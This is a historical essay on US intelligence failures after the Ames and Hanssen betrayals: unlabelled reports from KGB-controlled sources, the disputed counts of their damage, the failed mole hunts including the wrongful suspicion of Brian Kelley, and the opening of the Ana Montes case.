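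### How the warnings disappeared

CIA rules allowed officers to pass on information from a controlled source if the report made its origin clear. This was sensible, because a reader who knows that Moscow wants him to believe in a new radar learns something about Moscow, whether or not the radar exists. Without the warning, he could be misled about the radar.

The reports officer, who turned a source's raw information into a report and described the source for its readers, was best placed to add the warning. Reports officers were often the first to see the raw material, and some knew more about a source than the case officer who met him. The division's chief approved the reports, which then went to analysts and other readers. The most sensitive reports had a blue border around each page, and couriers hand-delivered some of these to the president.

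According to a January 1997 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, officers in the Directorate of Operations first suspected some of their sources in 1986, when the Soviets were still arresting the agents Ames had named. Time reports that CIA officials discovered the deception in 1991. The dates may both be right, because the committee was describing suspicion and Time something closer to knowledge. Unlabelled reports continued to go out for years after either date. Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, said the most troubling finding was that the CIA had not told its readers about sources it knew or suspected were under KGB control.

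Mid-level officers apparently decided to leave out the warnings because they believed they could separate the true material from the false. One of them sent senior officials 16 reports without disclosing that they came from controlled sources. He justified this by saying the information was still accurate and valuable. Much of it may have been, but he had no reliable way of knowing which parts. The best check on a doubtful source would have been a good source in the same ministry or design bureau, but after 1985 the CIA had very few such sources.

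Officers had other motives for passing on these reports. Investigators heard that some had feared a warning would distract readers from information they thought important. The Pentagon's research and weapons-buying staffs were constantly asking for raw intelligence on the Soviet military. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, has argued that the division simply needed to have sources and produce reports. The agency also rewarded its officers largely for the number of agents they recruited, which Deutch later set out to change. Time noted that the CIA had once played the same trick on the KGB, using secrets so good that many KGB officers won big promotions for obtaining them. Officers whose careers depend on a source have a strong reason not to doubt him, and this probably applied to the CIA as much as to the KGB.

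*The CIA*, a November 1995 opinion article by Powers, offers a darker explanation. If the reports had stopped, the president would have asked why, and the agency would have had to admit that its best spies in Russia had vanished and that it did not know why. Powers thinks the agency kept sending doubtful reports to avoid admitting this. That is possible, but he concedes that no proof of it would stand up in court. The lesser motives seem sufficient. They also better explain why the practice continued after the division replaced its chief reports officer, since his successors faced the same demand for reports and had the same few sources.

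The analysts had to rely on the reports officer's description of the source. They could test whether a report was plausible and whether it agreed with other reports, but these tests were little help. The Soviet officials who chose the feed material could make sure it was plausible, and it could agree with other reports either because it was true or because those reports also came from sources the KGB controlled.

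The Directorate of Operations was not to blame for every missing warning. Some CIA officials insisted that they had properly identified the doubtful sources. Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said other agencies received some indication of doubt about reports that reached presidents with none. Recipients could also remove warnings. By 1993 the CIA had begun attaching them, including one to a report on Russian anti-aircraft defences. Pentagon sources told Time that Air Force officials thought the report would help them defend their $73 billion F-22 fighter programme, and cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, then an under secretary of defence.

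### Counting the reports

Deutch's predecessor, James Woolsey, commissioned the damage assessment, which took a team of analysts and operations officers about a year and a half. CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a declassified memorandum, describes part of the method. The team asked the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services to list the blue-border reports that had a major impact on their programmes, policies or doctrine between January 1985 and February 1994. It would then check whether any came from sources Ames had compromised, and whether the Soviets had tampered with the information after the betrayal. Someone at the meeting pointed out that reports can be hard to recognise by their titles.

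In December 1995 Deutch said the team had identified about 900 reports. These were probably the ones that readers had listed as important, not everything the CIA had sent out about the Soviet Union and Russia. Among the other published figures, the larger counts mostly include the smaller ones.

| Number of reports | What it counts | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 900 | Reports from 1985–94 that the team identified for review | Deutch, December 1995 |
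| 95 | Reports from known or suspected controlled sources, sent without an adequate warning | Specter, November 1995; Deutch, December 1995 |
| 35 | The part of the 95 from sources the CIA believed were controlled | Specter and Deutch |
| 60 | The rest of the 95, from sources about whom the CIA had some suspicions | Deutch, as reported by Risen |
| 16 | Reports that one officer sent without disclosing that the source was controlled | Specter, in The Michigan Daily |
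| 11 | The part of the 35 that went to presidents | Specter, November 1995 |
| At least 3 | The part of the 95 that reached the president: one from the 35 and two from the 60 | Deutch, December 1995 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Specter gave his figure on 9 November, The New York Times reported it the next day, and Deutch gave his about a month later. By Specter's count, presidents received 11 reports from sources the CIA believed were controlled, but only one of Deutch's three reports came from such a source. Deutch said "at least", so his number need not contradict Specter's. The two may also have counted different things, since a blue-border report that a courier brings to the White House is not the same as an item in the president's own daily intelligence report. But neither man publicly identified the reports he meant, so this is a guess. It is safest to say that a few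 reports reached presidents, and perhaps about a dozen.

Time claimed that many of the blue-border reports reached Presidents Bush and Clinton, which is hard to reconcile with either figure unless the claim includes reports from genuine sources. Specter named Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton as recipients, with Clinton receiving at least one report between his election and his inauguration. The Senate committee's 1997 report names only Bush and Clinton.

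None of these figures is a count of false reports, since feed material is partly true. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, warned at the time that some of the material might not have been false at all. The readers of the 95 reports did not know to be suspicious of them.

### Did the reports change anything?

Specter's early statements made the damage sound enormous. On 31 October, the day of Deutch's first briefing, he said the Pentagon had spent millions of dollars on equipment it did not need. Within days, the reported figure was billions. Cornwell, writing in The Independent on 7 November, attributed that figure to officials and suggested that Moscow might have copied an American strategy from the late Cold War, exhausting the other side with an expensive arms race.

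The F-22 was the most common example, but a weak one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies*, published in early December, noted that the Air Force began developing the aircraft in the early 1980s, before Ames approached the KGB. An official who had worked on it said the design was based on solid knowledge of Soviet fighters. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said military intelligence had influenced him more than CIA reports. He also said he was under pressure to cut spending, and that the Pentagon reduced the F-22's capability when full development began. Both men were defending their own decisions, but the dates support them. Time reported that Pentagon officials privately doubted they could blame the CIA's reports for billions in waste. The magazine thought politics, rivalry between the armed services and lobbying by contractors already explained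 most of the waste.

The Pentagon's review panel, led by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported by mid-November that it had found no policy or weapons decision that the suspect reporting had shaped "in and of itself". James Clapper, the agency's previous director, told Congress much the same. According to the Senate committee's 1997 report, preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that the suspect reporting had played no significant role in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets.

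In a fuller statement in December, Deutch said the Soviets had tried to convince the United States that their country was still a superpower with strong military research. He said the effect on American weapons programmes ranged from "negligible" to "measurable, but only on the margin". The team singled out a late-1980s report on American general-purpose forces, some analyses that had altered plans for bases and supplies, and reporting that might have exaggerated Soviet and Russian work on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. It found no major case in which the Soviets had led American or NATO arms control negotiators to give up a military capability, or to accept inspection terms they would otherwise have refused. But Deutch believed the controlled reporting had played a "substantial role in framing the debate".

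This last judgement and the Pentagon's can both be correct, though they seem to conflict. No large weapons programme depends on one spy's report, so almost no report could have shaped a decision by itself. A series of reports might still make Soviet engineers seem more advanced than they were, and officials arguing about five different programmes might all start from that impression. Such an effect is real but almost impossible to measure, because nobody can rerun the meetings without the reports. The Pentagon also had an obvious interest in concluding that it had not wasted its money.

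Specter and Bob Kerrey, the committee's vice chairman, thought Deutch was claiming to know too much. The team had not examined every report from the suspect sources, and at that stage it had not included the State Department. Specter quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up some purchases at about $200 million. Even if that figure is right, it is far below the billions claimed earlier, which the public evidence does not support.

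Powers raised a different problem, that the supposed Soviet aim made little sense. American military spending under Reagan was already straining the Soviet economy, so Moscow had little to gain in the late 1980s by frightening Washington into spending more. He suggested, without direct evidence, that the KGB might instead have wanted to undermine Gorbachev's attempts to end the arms race, in effect deceiving its own leader as well as the Americans. Or the Soviet government might simply have thought it useful to look strong while it was losing influence and still had treaties to negotiate.

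The reports the CIA missed because it had lost agents may have mattered more than the misleading ones it received. Deutch said that losing the agents had made it harder to understand the struggle between Gorbachev and communist hard-liners, and to see how quickly Soviet and then Russian military technology was declining. Later it also made it harder to predict Boris Yeltsin's intentions on nuclear proliferation and towards Russia's newly independent neighbours. The two kinds of damage reinforced each other in hiding the military decline, because the agents who could have described it were dead or in prison while controlled sources were telling the CIA that Soviet weapons research was going well.

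### What the directors knew

The CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, recommended holding 12 people responsible for the missing warnings. Three of them, William Webster, Robert Gates and Woolsey, had led the agency in turn from 1987 until the end of 1994. They replied in a joint letter to Deutch that their subordinates had never told them the reports were tainted. They said they could not have known the sources were controlled before anyone understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986. They added that Hitz had inspected the Soviet division himself in 1991 and had not drawn attention to the problem.

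The Senate committee's 1997 report says that Hitz's office had made important criticisms of the division's counterintelligence work in March 1991. This is compatible with the directors' complaint, since those criticisms may not have mentioned the unlabelled reports to the White House. A CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received the 80-page document. Richard Kerr, the deputy director at the time, said he had never seen it. He did remember a debate inside the agency over whether some Soviet military documents from 1988, supplied by suspected controlled sources, were authentic. The CIA sent them to the Pentagon anyway.

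Powers found the directors' defence hard to believe. When a service loses its best spies at once, he argued, its leaders notice that the secrets have stopped arriving, and any experienced officer knows that the other side is now in control. He is right that the leadership knew about the losses; William Casey, the director until early 1987, knew by January 1986. But the directors could know that the Soviets had caught many agents without knowing that a particular report, three or five years later, came from a source the KGB was running. They depended for that on the same officers who had left out the warnings. The Los Angeles Times story in The Michigan Daily reported no evidence that any of the three had known.

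Kerrey thought they should have known, and that the CIA could not recover its credibility unless someone at the top took responsibility. Deutch declined to discipline them. Eleven of the 12 people on Hitz's list had already left the agency, which limited what Deutch could do. He reprimanded the one who was still there, barred two former officers from future employment, reprimanded or warned four others, and took no action against the remaining five.

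## How Ames and Hanssen escaped the people looking for them

By the end of 1985 the CIA's Soviet division knew that Howard could not have caused all its losses, but the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994. Hanssen had betrayed some of the same agents, and he stayed at the FBI for another seven years. Both agencies could look for a spy by giving employees lie-detector tests, checking their finances and backgrounds, examining what they read on computers, or working backwards from the agents who had been lost. The two men's positions helped them defeat some of these checks. Others failed through ordinary neglect, and the agencies never carried out some of the most useful ones.

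### Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and later moved to its New York office. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, he spent hours there in the closed file room reading about Soviet espionage, though his job on a criminal squad had nothing to do with it. The files let him identify some of the bureau's most important Soviet sources. He then arranged a transfer to counterintelligence, where his skill with computers put him in charge of the office's database. In November 1979 he offered his services to the GRU.

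*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, is the fullest public account of what Hanssen sold. William Webster, who chaired the commission, had run the FBI for part of the time while Hanssen was spying. Hanssen feared that a GRU officer known as Top Hat might be a threat to him, so he told the GRU that Top Hat was working for the Americans. Hanssen's first period of spying ended in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement with a message from the GRU.

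In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB. He had just left the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit, where he had learned about the bureau's most sensitive sources, and he named three of them, Boris Yuzhin, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. He said he was doing so to protect himself. Ames had given the KGB much the same information about them, so Moscow could compare the two accounts. The Soviets executed Motorin and Martynov and sentenced Yuzhin to 15 years of hard labour.

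Over the next six years Hanssen gave the KGB a full list of American double-agent operations, several years of intelligence budgets, and news that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. He stopped in December 1991. He later said he had felt guilty, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew a new search for a mole had begun. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent. The officer refused his package, and the Russian government, apparently suspecting a trap, complained to Washington. Hanssen followed the resulting FBI investigation on the bureau's computers. He went back to the KGB's successor in 1999, when he was deep in debt. The commission estimated that he handed over a total of 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks, for about $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

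Hanssen gave the KGB an analytical report on possible moles, according to the inspector general's public summary, so the KGB could read what the FBI suspected. The summary does not support the common claim that the FBI once assigned Hanssen to look for the mole who was in fact himself. It covers the FBI's studies of possible moles in the late 1980s without naming him among the people who worked on them. He may still have had some part in one, since he was a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit at the time and the full versions of the inspector general's report are classified.

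### Working backwards from the lost agents

A service that loses many agents at once can list everyone who knew about each one and see which names recur. The CIA did not do this systematically until 1991.

The CIA's Soviet division began by studying each case separately. William Casey, then the agency's director, asked a senior official to review the losses, and the official replied in nine or ten pages that problems within each case could explain them. On this theory, every operation contained "the seeds of its own destruction". Anyone who has spied for years has probably made mistakes, so an investigator who looks for one in an agent's file will usually find it. But individual mistakes could not explain why so many agents had been caught within a few months.

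Howard made the pattern harder to see because he had betrayed some of the agents. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA counted 16 recruited agents lost in 1985 and 1986. By mid-1988 the agency had concluded that Howard certainly knew about three of them, might have known about seven more, and could not have known about the other six. Those six losses needed another explanation, but the seven uncertain cases left room for argument about how many others did too.

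The two agencies tried repeatedly to find the cause.

| Years | Who searched | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–88 | CIA task force of four | Looked for common features in the lost cases | Drew up no formal list of suspects; faded as its members took on other work |
| 1986–87 | FBI task force of six | Tried to establish who had known about Motorin and Martynov | Reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI |
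| Late 1980s | FBI team studying old allegations | Worked forward from the 1950s | Had reached the 1960s by late 1988; the FBI abandoned the project in 1989 |
| 1988 | FBI team reviewing recent losses | Examined more than 50 compromised operations | Thought a mole in the CIA more likely than one in the FBI |
| 1991–93 | Joint CIA–FBI unit | Listed CIA employees with access to the lost cases | Concluded that the KGB had a mole in the CIA |
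| 1993–2001 | FBI, with CIA help | Looked for a mole thought to be worse than Ames | Pursued an innocent CIA officer before finding Hanssen |

The CIA kept its first mole-hunting team small so that a mole would be less likely to hear of it. Two of the four members had come out of retirement, and managers had not asked for anyone trained in investigation or finance. The team spent months investigating Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who had been involved with the KGB while serving at the US embassy in Moscow. If he had let Soviet officers into the building, they might have read the CIA's files there. By August 1987 most of the team had decided that he had not let them in.

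The FBI controlled its documents so poorly that its task force could not establish which employees had known about Motorin and Martynov. The task force therefore investigated none of those employees, but still reported that there was no evidence of a spy.

In 1991 the joint unit identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked 29 of them for closer attention. Ames was on every member's list, although some suspected others more. The unit's final report, in March 1993, included an appendix naming about 40 people with access, including Ames, but did not set out the evidence the unit had gathered against him. The report had no comparable list of FBI employees.

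The most direct way to find a mole is to ask someone inside the service that runs him. Ames and Hanssen both saw this danger and betrayed the agents who might have exposed them. From 1987 the CIA and FBI tried to recruit Soviet officers who could explain the losses, but this had produced little by the time Ames was arrested.

### Zhomov's explanation

The KGB meanwhile supplied its own explanations. It encouraged its officers to believe that Howard was mainly to blame. It made arrested agents contact people in the West as if they were still free. Between March and October 1986, a writer claiming to be a KGB officer sent a CIA officer in Bonn six anonymous letters, blaming the loss of one source on a technical breach at the CIA's Moscow station. The CIA later decided that the supposed KGB officer did not exist.

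The most elaborate deception relied on a real KGB officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) pieces the story together from public sources, which sometimes contradict one another. In May 1987, on the night train between Moscow and Leningrad, Zhomov passed an envelope to Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief. It held recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note in which Zhomov said he was tired of the Soviet system, had a failing marriage and wanted to go to America.

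An offer like this would normally have raised suspicion, but Zhomov did not fit the usual pattern of a false volunteer. The KGB rarely used its own staff officers as controlled sources because one who really defected could reveal too much. Orleans raises the possibility that Ames told the KGB what the CIA expected a false volunteer to look like.

Zhomov also set the rules for contact. On Friday evenings Downing would leave his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema, and Zhomov would pretend to search the briefcase inside while leaving documents in it. His job gave him an excuse for being there. It also gave him a reason to refuse a proper meeting, since he could say that his own men would notice his absence, so the CIA could never question him at length.

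He then warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send it a series of false volunteers. From July the KGB sent men who matched his descriptions, which made him convincing. He also gave the CIA an accurate list of the agents it had lost in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each, and said that superb KGB surveillance and clumsy CIA work had exposed them. Officers at the Moscow station already feared that the KGB had learned to follow them without being seen, so the story was easy to believe.

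Orleans dates this list to June, apparently of 1987, but that would put it before the false volunteers who were supposed to prove Zhomov's reliability. June 1988 would make more sense and would also match the Senate committee's account of an unnamed KGB officer who gave the CIA similar explanations that month, although the committee mentions only five lost cases. If the two accounts describe the same man, CIA officers disagreed about whether Zhomov was genuine and spent much of the next two years analysing what he had told them. In July 1990 Zhomov took the CIA's money and disappeared.

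By late 1986 some investigators had noticed that the KGB seemed to be running a deception campaign, and they correctly identified some of its tricks. But the committee found no sign that this brought them closer to asking whom the KGB was protecting.

### The money

In August 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia, on a salary of less than $70,000. He also had a Jaguar, and his telephone bills in Rome had reached $5,000 a month. He told colleagues that his wife came from a rich Colombian family.

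In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames and his wife told the Counterintelligence Center that she was unlikely to have money. The employee also knew about the lost agents and knew that Ames had been in a position to betray them. The only investigator working on the losses soon found that Ames had no recorded mortgage. The Treasury then supplied records of three large cash transactions. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, his superiors sent him to Europe to follow leads they considered more urgent.

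An earlier case may also have made the investigator cautious. In 1988 he had looked into another employee of the Soviet division who was spending far more than his salary, and found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames's explanation for his money was similar. In a December 1990 memorandum asking for a fuller investigation, the investigator suggested some innocent explanations, including insurance on Ames's mother and help from his wife's family.

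Later inquiries made Ames look less suspicious. The credit union reported that he had borrowed $25,000 towards the Jaguar. Security officials did not ask other banks, because they did not know they had the legal power to do so. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that his wife's family was well known and financially stable. That autumn the investigators put the case aside. Ames had obtained a notarised letter to show that the house was a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody ever asked him about it. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, concluded in 1994 that the stalled financial inquiry alone had delayed Ames's identification by at least two years.

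The FBI never asked Hanssen for a financial disclosure form, and he later said that a serious one would have deterred him more than any other measure. He kept cash from the KGB in a gym bag in his bedroom closet and put some of it into a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. Wauck and the supervisor later gave different accounts of the conversation, but the inspector general believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some action. The supervisor did nothing, and no FBI rule required him to pass the report on.

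### Background checks and polygraphs

American agencies periodically repeat the background investigation they do on new employees. The CIA did this thoroughly for Ames in early 1991. Colleagues reported that he drank at lunch, left his safe open, had a lot of contact with Soviet and East European officials and lived far beyond his salary. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back. A security officer read all this and decided it had no counterintelligence implications. The investigator working on Ames thought he had learned nothing new from it and did not arrange further interviews, partly because he feared alerting Ames.

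The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen only once, in 1996, twenty years after he joined. Its system did not let the investigators see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They did not interview him, and they spoke mainly to references he had suggested. The reinvestigation still produced several warning signs, which the FBI left unresolved.

A polygraph records pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying will change them. Ames took one in May 1986, about a year after he began spying, and was very worried about it. He reacted strongly when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work made him think about such approaches, and that he expected one in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought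 the first reaction remained unresolved, and saw other signs of deception when he answered questions about disclosing secrets.

Ames's second polygraph test began on 12 April 1991, the day the Office of Security received the results of his background investigation, but the examiners did not see them. They knew vaguely that there was a question about his money, but they asked only the usual financial questions because the investigators wanted the test to look routine. Ames seemed to be lying when he denied concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped and told him to come back. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner noted that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

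Both examiners later told the CIA's inspector general that they might have tested Ames differently if they had had fuller information. The investigators had asked for the test because of his unexplained money. Although the test barely touched on that subject, the result made them less suspicious of him and less worried about the money, and it helped persuade them to put the case aside.

Some former examiners said Ames passed the polygraph because their colleagues' friendly manner left him with little fear of being caught. The KGB had given him no special training and had told him to relax. Ames said that he might not have begun spying in 1985 if he had known a test was due the following year, which is some evidence that polygraphs can deter spies.

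The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph in his 25 years there. After Ames's arrest, the bureau's counterintelligence managers proposed random tests, but senior officials refused, largely because they feared that innocent employees would fail. The fear was reasonable, but the bureau put little in place of the tests.

### The computer records

For much of his career, Ames had little use for the CIA's computers, which he described as no better than electric typewriters, and carried paper out of the building. At the Counternarcotics Center, where he moved in December 1991, he found a network that let him copy secret messages onto floppy disks. The CIA had disabled copying to disk on many of its other terminals. Managers had also at one point given him wider computer access despite doubts about his trustworthiness, and he was surprised to find he could read about double-agent operations.

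Hanssen relied on computers much more. In 1992 he broke into the FBI's system and copied a secret document from the computer of the head of the Soviet section. He then became nervous and reported the break-in, claiming he had done it to demonstrate poor security. His superiors accepted this explanation. Five years later Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying for Moscow, was asked if he knew of other spies. Pitts said he did not know of any for certain but had heard about Hanssen's intrusion. The bureau took no action because it already knew about the intrusion from Hanssen's own report.

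In 1995 the FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer, mainly to find a place for a poor manager. For six years nobody supervised him or wrote an evaluation of his work. His desk had a terminal connected to the Automated Case Support system, which held the bureau's investigative files. He ran thousands of searches on it, including for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. When technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer.

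The FBI's case system recorded who had searched for what, but the bureau reviewed those records only when it already had an allegation against someone. Hanssen's searches could have provided the grounds for one. Webster's commission thought that a proper audit "would surely have flagged" him. That was a judgement in hindsight, but Hanssen had checked whether the bureau was watching the particular places where he left packages, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an FBI agent to do that.

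In the spring of 1999 Hanssen's searches led him to the FBI's most important Russian espionage case. Its files were not supposed to be on the system, but employees had uploaded many of them by mistake. The FBI was looking for a mole, who was Hanssen himself, but it suspected a CIA officer, and within a day Hanssen had that officer's name. He later said he contacted the Russians again partly to warn them and so "save" this man. He was at least as interested in the money, and had set himself a target of about $100,000.

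### The wrong man

The suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. The inspector general's summary does not name him, but he told his story on CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. Kelley had uncovered the Bloch case, which failed because someone warned the Russians. Only about seven people at the CIA had known about the case, and investigators ruled out all of them except Kelley. He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other cases that had gone wrong.

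The inspector general considered Kelley an understandable first suspect, but the FBI responded badly when the evidence failed to support its suspicion. It searched his house, tapped his telephones and arranged for him to take a polygraph on a pretext. He passed, and according to his lawyer, the investigators decided that only a perfect spy could have done so. An FBI employee posing as a Russian came to his door and offered him an escape route. Kelley reported the visit the next morning to a senior FBI official, who was in charge of the search for the mole. His lawyer says the team concluded that he had seen through the trick. Elena Modrzhinskaya had reasoned similarly about the Cambridge Five.

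In August 1999 the investigators confronted Kelley with a hand-drawn map of a park near his home. They believed it marked the places where he left documents, but it showed his jogging route. Hanssen lived even closer to the park. They had also asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether he talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs, questions that fitted Hanssen much better. The CIA suspended Kelley on full pay for about a year and a half, while the FBI told his family and friends that he was a Russian agent. CBS reported that eight of the roughly 25 investigators thought he was telling the truth.

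David Szady, who ran the investigation, said that the leads had pointed to the CIA, and that whenever his team looked at the FBI, the evidence led back to the CIA. But the inspector general found that the FBI had never opened even a preliminary inquiry into one of its own employees during this search, although it had information suggesting that the mole might work for the bureau. In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent who had studied the Pitts case, argued that Moscow had someone better placed in the FBI, because it had shown no interest in much of what Pitts could have supplied. He says his superiors told him that the FBI was 99.9 per cent sure it had no spy.

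The people who might have corrected the team had little influence over it. The CIA's investigators had a subordinate role in the search. Several senior FBI managers doubted that Kelley was guilty, but they left the judgement to the squad. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that left out these doubts and important weaknesses in the case. Prosecutors were still considering it when the FBI found out who the mole was.

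### What exposed them

The case against Ames began with his colleague's tip in 1989 but did not become convincing until 1992. The joint unit included Jeanne Vertefeuille, who had been working on the losses since 1986. According to Good Morning America, she investigated the losses with Sandy Grimes, whose original job had been to protect the CIA's new Soviet agents. One member of the unit compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, and in the spring of 1992 the deputy head of the Counterintelligence Center ordered the investigator to finish the financial inquiry.

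When the bank records arrived that August, the unit compared them with Ames's officially approved lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986. Many of his deposits matched the meetings. This made the other possible explanations for the money, a rich family or even Colombian smuggling, much less plausible.

The FBI opened a full investigation of Ames in 1993. It bugged his home, searched his office and, on 15 September, found a torn note in his rubbish about a secret meeting in Bogotá. The next month it searched his house and found computer files about his dealings with the KGB. He was due to attend a conference in Moscow in February 1994, and the FBI arrested him before he could leave.

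None of the routine checks helped to catch Ames. Banks had reported his large cash transactions and the CIA had kept some reports of his lunches, but these records helped only after someone who already suspected him put them together.

The evidence against Hanssen came from outside the FBI. According to CBS, the investigators spread word in Moscow that the United States would pay well for information they hoped would prove Kelley's guilt. They obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of the spy talking to his Soviet handler. The voice was not Kelley's. Some members of the team suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until someone recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

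In January 2001 the FBI moved Hanssen back to headquarters, offering him a senior computer-security job, so that it could watch him. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him. They arrested him six days later, after he left a package for the Russians.

### Careless spies

According to the inspector general's summary, Hanssen escaped detection for more than twenty years because of weak internal security and long-standing problems in the FBI's counterintelligence work, not because he was a "master spy". He used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and suggested that it recruit his best friend. While spying for the GRU, he even set up an FBI camera at a place where he exchanged packages. He took one important precaution, never telling the Russians his name, but this did not help once the FBI had a recording of his voice.

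Hitz reached a similar conclusion about Ames, whom he called "a careless spy". In 1993 Ames took a laptop full of secret documents to a conference in Turkey and let his superior use it to play games. The superior noticed a file called "VLAD", Ames's name for one of his KGB handlers.

The two agencies had different weaknesses, however. The FBI barely checked Hanssen, so it could have caught him, or perhaps deterred him, by doing what other agencies already did. The CIA carried out most of the standard checks on Ames, and several produced evidence against him. But different offices held the results, and each tended to be reassured by what another had found. Between October 1990 and August 1991, while these checks were under way, Ames worked in the Counterintelligence Center, the part of the CIA that was looking for the mole.

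We can conclude only so much from the carelessness of these two men, since a more careful spy might never have been caught. Some agents came under suspicion in May 1985, before Ames says he betrayed them. Leslie Wiser, the FBI agent who ran the Ames case, told Smithsonian Magazine (2015) that "the timeline just didn't work" for Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer whom Moscow recalled that month. Ames may have misremembered or lied about the date, or someone else may have betrayed them. The Intercept (2022) reported on a book by Robert Baer, a former CIA officer, about a search in the 1990s for another mole at the agency, which never led to charges. Rita (2023), in *Former Intelligence Officer Responds to "The Fourth Man"*, pointed out that Baer relied mainly on a few retired counterintelligence officers. Their suspicions may be right, but the Kelley case is a good reason to want more evidence.

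## How a spy who wrote the analysis could influence policy: Ana Montes

The FBI arrested Ana Montes at her office in Washington on 21 September 2001, seven months after it arrested Hanssen. Montes was an analyst, and unlike Hanssen and Ames, she had never hunted spies or handled agents. She had covered Cuba since February 1993 and became the DIA's leading analyst on it, so for more than eight years a Cuban agent helped write the Pentagon's assessments of Cuba. Much of what she gave away is known, but it is much harder to establish whether she also distorted the American view of Cuba.

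### What a senior analyst decides

An analyst influences policy first by choosing which raw reports to use, then by choosing how to word the findings. "Cuba could make biological weapons" and "Cuba is trying to make them" might come from the same few reports, but a defence secretary would react very differently to each.

The draft then goes to other agencies, which can object or propose changes. This is a real check, but reviewers can notice a doubtful sentence more easily than a missing report. Senior analysts also brief officials in person and answer questions on the spot, with no other agency checking the answers.

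According to the DoD Office of the Inspector General, Montes wrote reports, represented the DIA in meetings with other agencies, and won praise for her briefings to senior American and foreign officials. She also helped draft the national directives on what collectors should find out about Cuba from human sources. This gave her some say over the evidence that she and every other Cuba analyst would later read. A senior DIA official told The Washington Times that she had contacts among the White House staff who dealt with Cuba.

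Her influence had limits. DIA managers gave her their hardest jobs, but analysts and managers at agencies outside the Pentagon thought less of her.

### A spy who took no documents

Montes became a spy out of anger at American policy in Nicaragua. A fellow student at Johns Hopkins University introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and over dinner in New York in December 1984 she agreed to help. She secretly visited Cuba the following March and applied to the DIA in June. After her arrest she insisted that applying had been her own idea, although her lawyer had told prosecutors that the Cubans directed her to do it.

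At the DIA she worked on El Salvador and Nicaragua before moving to Cuba. She memorised what she read and wrote it down later, so she never carried classified papers out of the building. She met her Cuban contacts every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants near Washington's metro stations. She assumed that the DIA could monitor her computer, so she searched only for subjects that she could justify as part of her job. An audit like the one that might have exposed Hanssen would probably have found nothing. The Cubans paid her little more than expenses, so she had no unexplained money either.

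The DIA had some warning about her honesty. She had made false statements when she applied for the job, and in 1991 a security reviewer noted that she was inclined to "twist the truth". The DIA renewed her access because the false statements were by then six years old. The next year she used privacy law to request her own security file, photographed it and gave it to the Cubans. She also passed a polygraph.

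Montes admitted revealing the identities of four undercover American intelligence officers, Golden reported in March 2002 in *Pentagon's Top Cuba Expert Pleads Guilty to Espionage*. According to The Tico Times, she also exposed American eavesdropping equipment hidden in Cuba. A DIA official thought it might have mattered even more that she could tell Havana what the United States did not know about Cuba's armed forces. Knowing those gaps would show Cuba what it could safely hide.

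The most serious charge against Montes concerns a 1987 attack on a military base in El Salvador. *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*, by the Center for Free Cuba, an advocacy group critical of the Cuban government, links her information to the deaths of 65 Salvadoran soldiers and at least one American. Kilroy, a former Army intelligence officer, notes that she had visited the base a few weeks earlier but has never admitted helping the attackers. Her visit makes the charge plausible but does not prove it.

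### The colleague's report of 1996

On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two unarmed aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Florida-based exile group, and killed four people. The Pentagon called in Montes the next day, and for about two weeks she advised the American military on the crisis as its Cuba expert while spying for the Cuban government.

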